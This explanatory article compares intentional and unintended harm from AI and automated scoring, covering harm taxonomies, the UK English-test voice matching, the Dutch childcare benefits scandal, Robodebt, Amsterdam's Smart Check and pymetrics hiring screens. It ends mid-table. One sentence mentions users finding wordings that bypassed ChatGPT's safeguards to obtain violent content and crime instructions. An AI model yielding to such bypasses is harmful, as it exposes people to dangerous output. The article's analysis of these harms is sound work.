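# AI harm without malicious intent compared with deliberate misuse

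## How AI harm is sorted by intent

Researchers, companies and governments commonly sort harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems by whether someone intended it, though they disagree about where to draw the line and how much the distinction explains. The systems range from chatbots that can write malicious code to simple scoring formulas that a welfare office or a bank applies to its files.

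Misuse is the use of an AI system by someone who intends harm, against the developer's wishes. In 2023, for example, users of the forum 4chan used ElevenLabs' voice generator to produce hateful and violent speech in the voices of celebrities. In 2016, Chicago police began to rely on ShotSpotter, a system that detects the sound of gunfire so that officers can go to the scene. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes both cases and cites an evaluation of the following six years in Chicago. ShotSpotter led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before, and officers reached emergency callers later and were less likely to arrest the offender. Hoffmann classes that result as unintended. The harm was also spread over a great many callers, few of whom could have known why the police were late.

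A bad-actor account attributes a harm to someone who wanted to cause it. This fits the cloned voices well but doesn't fit the slow patrol cars at all. Public discussion of AI danger relies heavily on such accounts of hackers, fraudsters and terrorists. How much of the harm do they explain, and does looking for a culprit make the rest harder to see and prevent?

### Accident, misuse and structure

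By the late 2010s, many people who worked on AI risk divided it into accidents and misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a machine learning research agenda, defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from machine learning systems, for instance when designers give them the wrong objective. Misuse meant that a person had used a system for harmful purposes.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that dividing harm into misuse and accidents misses a great deal, because both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misused the technology or a system misbehaved. Policy then concentrates on the same step, with ethical guidelines for engineers, limits on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for the guilty. The chain of causes is often much longer. Their example is the European railway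 network of 1914, which ran as intended and which nobody had misused. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, its interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, helping to cause the First World War.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective to the misuse and accident perspectives, to cover risks that come from incentives, institutions and interactions. The test is whether the danger would fall much if one person behaved differently, for example if a would-be attacker lost interest or an engineer took more care. If it would, the misuse and accident perspectives are adequate. If the danger would stay about the same because somebody else would soon do the same thing, the cause lies in the situation. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow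 moving.

In their account, AI can change the situation people are in, and that situation can change how people build AI. As an example of the first, if better data analysis let one state track another's hidden nuclear missiles, both would have reason to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. An example of the second is the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision software, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the project. A better vision system would therefore not have helped much.

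The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a kind of risk. The Uber crash, for example, had structural causes but also involved some incompetence, so it belongs under two headings. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, though one can still ask how much a change of incentives would reduce a particular risk. Others do treat structural risk as a category. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists structural risks alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes.

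The most prominent current scheme comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions range from fabricated information to scenarios in which AI systems escape anyone's control. Systemic risks include effects on the labour market and on people's ability to make their own choices.

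This resembles the 2019 division except in the third category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe classified harms by their source, whereas the systemic category is based mostly on how widely a harm spreads. The 2026 edition is also narrower than the 2025 edition, concentrating on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the earlier edition covered. A lender's scoring formula or a police gunfire detector falls largely outside its scope. This was a deliberate choice, meant to complement other assessments, but it means the three categories omit much of the unintended harm from AI.

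"Systemic risk" itself has three meanings, and writers on AI use all of them:

- For Bengio and colleagues it is risk that results from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. Fewer openings for junior writers would be an example.
- In the European Union's AI Act it is the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models. A single model that helped someone make a biological weapon could pose a systemic risk in this sense, though Bengio and colleagues would file the same danger under malicious use.
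- In finance, where the term is much older, it means that one firm's collapse may bring down others, because they are waiting for its payments or hold the same falling assets. No AI need be involved.

### Six mechanisms

Hoffmann, a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, started from cases instead of definitions. She used more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of reported harms and near misses, to trace how the use of a system led to harm. She identified six recurring mechanisms and checked them against a fresh random sample.

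Three of the categories involve intent, but they differ in who has it. In harm by design, the developer and the user want the same thing. The makers of "nudify" apps, for example, build them to produce sexual images of people without their consent. Weapons that use AI to find targets also belong here, even when armies use them lawfully, so the category is not limited to wrongdoing. In misuse, only the user intends harm. Groups of trolls on TikTok, for example, have reported posts by minority creators in large numbers, knowing that the platform's software sometimes removes posts that many people flag. In attacks on AI systems, outsiders exploit a weakness in the system. Soon after ChatGPT's release, people found wordings that bypassed its safeguards and made it produce violent content and instructions for crimes. Such attacks are hard to distinguish from misuse, and Hoffmann acknowledges that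 people often attack a system in order to misuse it.

Unintentional mechanisms account for most of the sampled incidents. One of these, AI failure, covers errors, malfunctions and biased output. For example, Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people should receive, and many of them lost hours although their health had not changed. The program mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, producing wrong results for more than 19% of the people in the scheme. These mistakes came to light only through a lawsuit.

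Human oversight fails when the people who are supposed to catch a system's errors do not. NarxCare, a tool used by American doctors and pharmacists, gives each patient a risk score for opioid misuse and overdose. The company behind it says the score should only inform a decision, and doctors are formally free to overrule it. But many states require doctors to consult the tool before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some of those states the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences have cut prescriptions even to patients who legitimately need them.

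Integration harm is the least familiar of the six. The system works as designed and nobody attacks or misuses it, but it does damage because of the setting where people use it. Hoffmann's examples include ShotSpotter in Chicago and Starbucks' scheduling software, which matched shifts to the number of customers it predicted. The Starbucks schedules kept changing, often at short notice, so staff could no longer count on a steady income. The right remedy depends on how the harm arises. Stronger security may stop an attacker, but more accurate predictions might have made the Starbucks schedules worse for staff.

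### Between malice and accident

Hoffmann's two columns, intentional and unintentional, are a simplification, as she acknowledges. Incidents range from harms nobody could have foreseen to plain malice. Many fall in between, where developers or the organisations using a system neglected to think about its effects or disregarded a harm that was easy to foresee. Classifying these cases correctly requires knowing what those people knew and discussed, which outsiders rarely do. Hoffmann treats doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary, which is a reasonable convention but enlarges the unintentional column.

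Lawyers have had words for the middle of the spectrum for a long time. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* set out five steps:

| Step | What the person knew or wanted |
|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would follow as a side effect |
| Recklessness | Knew there was a chance of it |
| Negligence | Should have known there was a chance |
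| Accident | Could not have been expected to know |

The Uber engineers did not want anyone to die, but they knew they were switching off an emergency brake, which puts their conduct close to recklessness rather than pure accident. Starbucks is harder to classify. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that the company meant to cause its workers hardship, but anyone who looked at the schedules would have foreseen it. Whether the company was negligent or knowingly accepted the hardship as a side effect depends on what its managers had been told.

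David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that neither category fits the way he expects AI to create existential risk ("x-risk"), the possibility that it causes human extinction. He expects somewhat selfish people to accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large gain to themselves, much as with climate change. In his view, calling the harm an accident suggests that it was unpredictable, which excuses developers who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests a villain, though almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He asks others to stop using the distinction, at least without caveats.

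Several AI safety researchers disagreed in the comments. John Wentworth said that to him an industrial "accident" normally means an obvious risk that nobody dealt with. Rohin Shah said that everyone calls the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, yet people still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that excused everyone instead, because it implies that no particular person or firm did wrong. Krueger called this a good point. Rob Bensinger doubted that "recklessness" would work better, because researchers would notice no reckless feelings in themselves and conclude that the warning was meant for others.

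Steven Byrnes made a more practical defence. He wrote that newcomers tend to assume talk of AI catastrophe is about someone who wants one, so he needs a short way to tell them that he means a disaster its makers did not want. But he conceded that the two words do not cover every case. If two countries sent advanced AI systems to war and humanity died in the crossfire, the systems might have done what their designers asked, and neither country would have to be a bad actor.

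The critics have the stronger argument about blame, since inquiries into accidents routinely assign it. Krueger's objection to pairing accidents with misuse still stands, and he later said it was his main one. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows how the explanation of a disaster affects which remedies people seek. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview that separates accidents from misuse and misalignment, presents it as an accident in which well-intentioned engineers were let down by a faulty seal. Someone who looks no further than that explanation will want better seals. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) treat *Challenger* and the 737 MAX crashes as cases of organisations drifting towards failure, and they argue that AI companies face the same pressures.

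One way to avoid this dispute is to postpone the question of blame. Systems safety engineers distinguish a loss from a hazard, which is a condition of the system that could lead to a loss. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies that distinction to AI and recommends designs that prevent hazards from arising. Engineers can remove a hazard without deciding whether the people who left it there were careless or unlucky.

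### The English-language tests

A British immigration case brings most of these difficulties together. It also introduces some terms that apply to almost every automated decision.

In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* showed organised cheating in the Test of English for International Communication, with candidates paying test centres to have a fluent stand-in take the speaking test for them. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, accepted the exam as proof of English for student and other visas. The exam used a score, which is a number assigned to a person or an object, and a threshold, which is the cut-off that turns the number into a decision. Speaking was marked out of 200, and candidates needed at least 120 to study in Britain. Software that compares voices typically works in the same way, scoring how alike two recordings are and counting them as a match if the score is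 above a threshold.

Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that ran the exam, used software to look for a single voice speaking under several candidates' names. Two trained listeners then checked each match. Hoffmann cites this as a striking failure of human oversight. In her account, the software flagged 97% of the recordings, an obvious sign that something was wrong, yet the listeners declared more than half of those tests invalid. She suspects automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

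The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) gives different figures. The software flagged 88% of some 66,000 tests taken in Britain and abroad. The listeners upheld 58% of those matches and had at least some doubt about the other 42%. The 97% is a later figure for the share of British tests that ETS finally ruled either invalid (33,663) or "questionable" (22,476), a label it also gave to tests from centres with many invalid results. ETS cleared only 2,222 outright.

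The listeners rejected two in five of the machine's matches, so they were not simply approving its answers. They may still have been biased towards accepting them, but ETS ran no pilot and used no control group, so there is no way to tell how often they would have "confirmed" a match between two honest candidates. Deference is easier to see at the Home Office. Five civil servants visited ETS in 2014, none with expertise in voice recognition, and for two years the department revoked the visas of people with invalid results without asking an independent expert whether the method worked.

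Experts disagreed about how many of those people were false positives, meaning honest candidates wrongly marked as cheats. In 2015, an expert engaged by the National Union of Students thought that the software might be wrong in 1% to 20% of cases and the listeners in up to 30%. In 2016, the Home Office's own expert put the final error at well under 1%, assuming that a 2% error rate from a trial with a similar exam carried over. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used. In *DK and RK* (2022), an appeal ruling on two such cases, the Upper Tribunal settled on 1% or possibly 3% and called the voice matching "clearly and overwhelmingly reliable".

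Those percentages seem to be shares of the tests marked invalid, not of the tests taken by honest candidates. When most of the people tested have cheated, an honest candidate's risk of being wrongly accused can be high even if few accusations are wrong. If 1% of the 33,663 invalid markings were wrong, about 340 honest tests were marked invalid. The other honest tests were the 2,222 that ETS cleared, if all of those were honest, and an unknown part of the 22,476 questionable ones. An honest candidate's chance of being wrongly accused was therefore between 1.3% and 13%.

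A correctly matched voice recording could also be filed under the wrong person's name. Peter Sommer, a professor of digital evidence and an expert witness for one of the students, told a parliamentary committee in 2016 that the files he had seen lacked the candidates' identity numbers, and that test centre staff, some of them criminals, had controlled the records. *TOEIC Common Documents*, a collection from Bindmans, the law firm that instructed him, includes his statement. The Upper Tribunal replied that he had shown how errors could happen but had not found one, and that fraudsters had every reason to put the right customer's name on each result. It upheld ETS's process again in a 2024 ruling.

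By 2019 courts had convicted 25 people from organised crime groups over the cheating, and the National Audit Office thought it reasonable to conclude that cheating had been widespread. Any harm to honest students came from the effort to catch dishonest ones, and nobody at the Home Office need have intended it. But the auditors found no evidence that the department had checked whether the list included innocent people, which on the lawyers' scale is closer to negligence than to accident. At least 11,000 people who had taken the test left the country, about 2,500 of them by force, though some may have had other reasons to leave. People with invalid or questionable results won some 3,600 first-round appeals, mostly on human rights grounds. The Home Office analysed only the first 385 that it lost. In 17% of those the student had proved that they did not cheat, and in another 57% the cheating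 was not proven.

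## Welfare fraud scoring in the Netherlands and elsewhere

The Dutch childcare benefits affair, like the British language-test cases, began with a search for cheats. During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay money they had already spent on day care. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and many parents were still waiting for full compensation at the end of 2026.

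### The search for fraudsters

The Netherlands introduced its childcare benefit in 2005. It refunds a third of the cost of registered day care to families with high incomes and up to 96% to families with low incomes. The tax authority pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so some honest parents will always have to return a surplus. Paying in advance also attracts fraudsters, who can collect the money before anyone checks the claim.

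Dutch politicians had worried about welfare fraud since the 1980s. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on the official inquiries into the affair, the government feared that people with malicious intentions were abusing the system. From 2011 it brought in harsher and more automated controls on childcare benefits, with little room for individual circumstances. In 2013 the National Ombudsman said there was less benefit fraud than the government claimed, and pointed out that fraud made up only 0.0001% of spending on the basic state pension. But it is much harder to cheat on a pension than on an advance for day care, so the figure proves little about childcare.

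The tax authority also needed to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods. This gave it a reason to demand as much as possible, whether or not an accusation was correct.

### The risk model

In 2013 the tax authority adopted a "risk classification model", which scored new applications and renewals on several dozen risk factors. An application received one or more points for each factor whose criteria it met, depending on the factor's weight, and the total was its risk score. The developers had compared past applications that officials considered correct with ones they considered incorrect, so a new application scored higher the more it resembled the incorrect ones. The model was also partly self-learning, meaning it could change its scoring without a programmer's intervention.

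The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. The highest-scoring ones went to a civil servant, who could not see why the model had picked them.

One of the model's factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and a "no" raised the score. Citizenship did not affect a parent's entitlement to the money, since anyone who lived in the Netherlands legally and worked or studied could claim. The government told Amnesty International that taking citizenship into account did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. This is hard to accept because, although the model treated Ghanaians and Canadians alike, it scored both higher than Dutch parents with the same claim.

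The Dutch Data Protection Authority, whose 2020 report first set out these details, found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Staff had also used nationality outside the model. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants who had that nationality. At least 97% of the people investigated were not subjects of the alert and came under suspicion only because of their nationality.

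Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that the odds of selection by the risk model were 8.39 times as high for people of foreign descent as for people of Dutch descent in 2014, and 5.74 times as high in 2018. The citizenship question cannot explain the whole difference, because many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens. Other factors in the model may have been proxies, neutral-looking facts that tend to go with a person's origin.

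### Why most alarms are false

Even if the model had been quite accurate and free of such bias, it could still have flagged mostly innocent people, because fraud is rare. In a hypothetical example, an office receives 100,000 claims and uses a score that flags 90% of fraudulent claims and only 5% of honest ones.

| Share of claims that are fraudulent | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Honest share of all flagged claims |
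|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 33% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 98% |

The score is equally good in every row, but the base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent, changes. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of fraudulent claims that the score catches and *f* the share of honest claims that it flags by mistake, then the share of flagged claims that are honest is (1 − *b*)*f* / [(1 − *b*)*f* + *bd*]. When *b* is very small, honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones so heavily that most flagged claims can be honest even when *f* is small. The language tests were the reverse case, since most of the people tested had probably cheated.

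Raising the threshold for flagging a claim reduces false positives but misses more fraud. Suppose a stricter threshold flags 1% of honest claims and 60% of fraudulent ones. If 1% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, the office would flag 600 fraudulent claims and 990 honest ones. It would miss 400 fraudulent claims, and most of the people it flagged would still be innocent.

Another problem with the Dutch model was that it estimated the risk that an application was inaccurate, rather than fraudulent. Parents who estimate their hours and income in advance are bound to make mistakes, and most mistakes are not fraud. The model may well have been fairly good at finding inaccurate applications. Flagging them would have done limited harm if the authority had then asked the parents to correct the form.

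### How a small error became a large debt

The tax authority suspended payments as soon as the model selected someone, then asked for more evidence of entitlement. Parents who asked which document was missing, or what the authority believed to be false, often got no answer. A civil servant could label a parent a fraudster for any mistake, however small.

A missing signature on the day-care contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's share of the cost, was enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future payments. The authority read the law as all or nothing, and the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted that reading until 2019.

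A hypothetical low-income family might have day-care bills of €15,000 a year. The benefit would cover 96%, or €14,400, and the parents would have to pay the other €600. If they paid only €500, a proportionate correction would be small, but under the all-or-nothing rule they would have to repay the full €14,400. Poorer families faced the largest demands because they had received the most help.

The authority applied a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", to supposed fraudsters who had to repay more than €3,000 in total or had received more than €10,000 in a year. It inferred intent from these amounts alone and checked nothing else. A family with several children in day care for 32 hours a week could easily receive more than €10,000. Parents with this label could not repay in instalments, and the authority set the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of requests for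 payment plans more quickly.

Families lost jobs and homes, and some parents became ill or divorced. Dagblad010's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026), a news agency report, says the authorities took more than 2,000 children from affected families into care. The government plans to apologise to the children in January 2027.

### What officials knew

A parliamentary committee investigated the affair in 2020. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, found that for years parents had no chance of proving their innocence. The cabinet resigned the following month and admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents with foreign or dual nationality. Amnesty International called the model racial profiling and found that the tax authority had never assessed its risks to human rights before using it.

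Officials said they aimed to protect public money, and none of this shows that they wanted to ruin innocent families. In January 2021 prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation of the tax authority. But "non-malicious" describes the officials' aim better than their conduct. They chose to count foreign citizenship against people and to record deliberate intent without looking for evidence of it. Some called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest", which suggests contempt rather than carelessness.

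In 2016 and 2017 four public advisory bodies, among them the National Ombudsman and the Court of Audit, warned that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. In August 2017 the Ombudsman published a report on 232 families whom the tax authority had treated with disproportionate harshness. Whistle-blowers and lawyers also raised the alarm. On the legal scale from intent to accident, the early mistakes may count as negligence. After these warnings, continuing to demand tens of thousands of euros from people on low incomes was at least reckless. Causing the hardship comes close to oblique intent, because anyone who sends such a demand to a poor family knows the harm it will do.

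The algorithm is less to blame for the scandal than its fame suggests. Amnesty International calls it a "small but important" aspect. If the tax authority had chosen the same number of parents by lottery and treated them the same way, it would still have ruined many families, though fewer of them would have been of foreign descent. A better model would have spread the injustice more evenly, but ending it required a different rule on repayment and officials willing to listen to the parents.

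### Counting and compensating the victims

By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims. The whole recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then, according to the Vaste commissie voor Financiën's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the government's answers to parliament's finance committee. Just over €1.7 billion of that was compensation paid under the two basic schemes. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000. About 60% received exactly that after a full assessment of their case, and the average was about €40,400.

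The agency that pays the compensation has repeated some of the old faults. It turned away 14,805 parents after a first check, then recognised them as victims after a full review. Courts have ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

Parents can also claim for further losses, such as a lost home or business. More than 20,000 had done so by June 2026, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament from Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible for compensation. She expected about 26,000 claims in total and hoped to settle them by the end of 2027. In September she warned that this target was at risk. One foundation handling the claims was completing about 300 a month but needed to complete at least 675, Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen,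 staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported.

More people may also have a claim. In a ruling published on 25 November, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the ruling in December, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

The number of families the tax authority wronged is now in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). That would be nearly half of everyone it had recognised as victims. NRC relied on seven people closely involved and on internal emails and memos. Palmen called the account incorrect and incomplete. The dispute is partly about parents who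 lost the benefit because, according to the tax authority, they had not answered its letters. Palmen wrote that mailing records can show that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent replied.

Palmen gave no figure of her own. She refused to reopen the cases because that would delay other claims and leave parents in uncertainty again, so the true number will probably remain unknown. Her reasons are understandable, but because the tax authority handled individual cases poorly, the state cannot reliably tell whom it harmed.

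### Robodebt and the Arkansas formula

Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar damage with much simpler arithmetic. From 2015 the government took the annual income in people's tax records, divided it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight while on benefits. This method gives wrong figures for anyone whose earnings vary. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The benefits she correctly received then look like an overpayment. People in her position had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old.

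The government claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people in this way before it stopped relying on averages in 2019. In 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method was not lawful under existing legislation, and that the proposal put to the cabinet the next year had not disclosed the problem. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Robodebt is therefore harder to describe as a mistake than the Dutch affair, where the clearest warnings came after the system was running.

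This kind of harm can occur even when nobody is looking for fraud. In Arkansas, a faulty formula cut disabled people's hours of home care. The people affected complained repeatedly, but Hoffmann notes that neither the state agency nor the company that supplied the software found the errors until the case went to court. The Arkansas patients had much the same problem as the Dutch parents, who could not learn what they had supposedly done wrong, and the Australians, who had to disprove a debt that the government had never properly established.

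### Amsterdam's fairer model

After the national scandal, Amsterdam tried to do better. It built Smart Check, a model to screen applications for social assistance, and published documents, code and results when journalists asked for them. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed the material with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* and published the findings in 2025.

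The city wanted to use Smart Check to investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a larger share of those cases. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform the city's caseworkers. Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of which stated gender or ethnic background. It was a type of model designed so that people can see how each piece of information affects the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, call the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. A high score did not lead to automatic rejection.

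The developers trained the model on records of past investigations. These records reflected the caseworkers' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective. The records were also unrepresentative, because caseworkers had labelled more than half of the applications in the training data "investigation worthy", whereas they normally flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare population.

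Amsterdam then tested the first version on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. Whether it was biased against people without Dutch citizenship depended on how one measured it:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
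| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last because flags against them were more often wrong.

Better engineering cannot generally remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group whose applications merit investigation, *t* the share of those that the model catches, and *w* the share of its flags that are wrong. The share of blameless people it flags is then *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × *w*/(1 − *w*). If two groups have the same *t* and *w* but different values of *p*, the model must flag a larger share of blameless people in the group with the higher *p*. In the table's figures, *p* is about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. Part of that difference may come from biased judgements by caseworkers, which no formula can detect.

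Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that the burden of needless investigations would be spread evenly. The developers reweighted the past cases and retrained the model. They gave less weight to "investigation worthy" applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one, and did the opposite for applicants who had not merited investigation. In tests on the earlier data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

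In 2023 the city used the new version on live applications for three months. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Smart Check also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and investigators were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. The city shelved the project that November.

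Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations and would have been easy to correct. Nobody has explained the reversed bias as convincingly. The mix of applicants may have changed since the training data was collected, and with only three months of applications, some of the difference may be chance. Smart Check had entirely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so there was nothing left to compare it with.

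### The case for scoring

Welfare offices cannot investigate every claim in depth, so they have to choose which ones to investigate. Amsterdam's Smart Check looks less bad when compared with selection by caseworkers, which also treated groups unevenly. The city found that caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men. They also appeared to wrongly investigate people with only Dutch nationality more often than people with a foreign one, the opposite of what many critics would expect. The city learned how uneven these selections were only because it needed a baseline for the model it was building.

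The national figures show a similar pattern. Equinet's odds ratio for the risk model in 2014 was 8.39, compared with 16.10 for investigations by CAF, a team that looked for organised fraud. The model over-selected people of foreign descent, and investigators looking for suspicious groups did so even more. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because CAF had a different task and sometimes investigated all the clients of one childcare agency at once. Still, it is evidence against the idea that the tax authority would have treated everyone equally without an algorithm.

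An office can also test a fraud score on old cases before it affects anyone, and can change the threshold for everybody in an afternoon, whereas retraining hundreds of caseworkers is slow and the result is hard to check. Most honest claimants may benefit too if low scores mean quick approval.

These advantages depend on somebody doing the tests. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency CNAF had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam did run the tests, and it stopped because of the results. This is good evidence that a careful city can catch a bad model early, but the pilot failed to show that scoring finds more problems with fewer investigations, which was the reason for building the model.

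In May 2026 a Dutch commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported. A halt would prevent another risk model like the tax authority's, but caseworkers would again choose whom to investigate, and Amsterdam's figures suggest that their selections need auditing too. Checking a random sample of claims would give an office a fair baseline for judging both models and caseworkers. It would also mean investigating some people whom nobody suspects, so innocent families would have to be able to go through an investigation without losing their income.

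## Automated screening of job applicants

Large employers, like welfare offices, receive far more applications than their staff can read. More than 90% of employers in the United States use algorithms to rank or filter job applicants, and many of them buy the software from the same few companies. Applicants rarely learn how the software scored them. Unlike the Dutch parents, who received letters demanding money, they often get only a standard rejection or no reply.

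For a long time outsiders could study these systems only by sending fake applications or by examining one employer at a time. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the records of pymetrics, a supplier that screened applicants for many employers. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Most of the positions were office jobs, though about one application in eight was for manual work such as moving materials. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential business information but could not block or change their findings.

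### From games to a recommendation

pymetrics asked applicants to play 12 or 16 online games instead of reading their CVs. The games were designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier, a program that learns to tell two groups apart. One group was at least 50 people who already did the job at that employer, and the other was random people from the pymetrics database. New applicants were scored from 0 to 1, with a higher score the more their play resembled that of the existing staff. Those who scored above 0.5 were labelled "recommend" and those below "do not recommend". On average, the models recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position.

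The employer then decided whom to interview. Bommasani and colleagues do not know how managers used the labels, and some clients saw three or five bands instead of two. The researchers treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because an average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read. That is reasonable, but a recommendation is much weaker evidence of success, since most recommended applicants cannot have got the job.

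The study also did not measure how well anyone would have done the job. Other researchers have questioned whether play in such games predicts performance at work. The classifier learned what an employer's current staff had in common, so if past managers had favoured one kind of person, it could continue to favour applicants who played like the existing staff.

### The adverse-impact test

American law allows two kinds of discrimination claim. In a claim of disparate treatment, the applicant alleges that an employer deliberately treated people worse because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. In a claim of disparate impact, the applicant doesn't have to allege intent, only that a practice that looks neutral excludes one group much more often than another. Federal guidelines from 1978 set a test of adverse impact, often called the four-fifths rule, for when a gap between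 groups deserves scrutiny.

The test compares a group's selection rate, *s*₁, with the rate of the most selected group, *s*₂. Adverse impact requires both of the following:

- The impact ratio, *s*₁/*s*₂, is below 0.8.
- The gap is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. The researchers calculate *z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)], where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups and *p* is the selection rate of both groups together, (*s*₁*n*₁ + *s*₂*n*₂)/(*n*₁ + *n*₂). The gap is significant if *z*, ignoring its sign, is at least 1.96.

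Suppose a model recommends 120 of 200 White applicants and 20 of 50 Black applicants. The recommendation rates are 60% and 40%, the impact ratio is 0.67 and *z* is about −2.5, so there is adverse impact. If the model recommended 24 of 40 White applicants and 4 of 10 Black applicants, the rates and the ratio would be the same, but *z* would be only about −1.1 and the gap could easily be due to chance.

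Adverse impact can prompt an investigation and serve as evidence in court, but it does not by itself make a hiring practice illegal. The outcome of a case may depend largely on whether a less discriminatory method would have met the same business need. The pymetrics records do not show which other models the company could have built, so they are not enough to determine whether such a method was available.

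### Acceptable on average

Researchers from pymetrics had earlier pooled all the company's recommendations and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues also found no such gap in the pooled data, where the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of about 0.90. They then tested each position separately, because discrimination is assessed job by job under the guidelines, and many positions failed.

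| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to the White rate | Positions with adverse impact, uncorrected | Positions with adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
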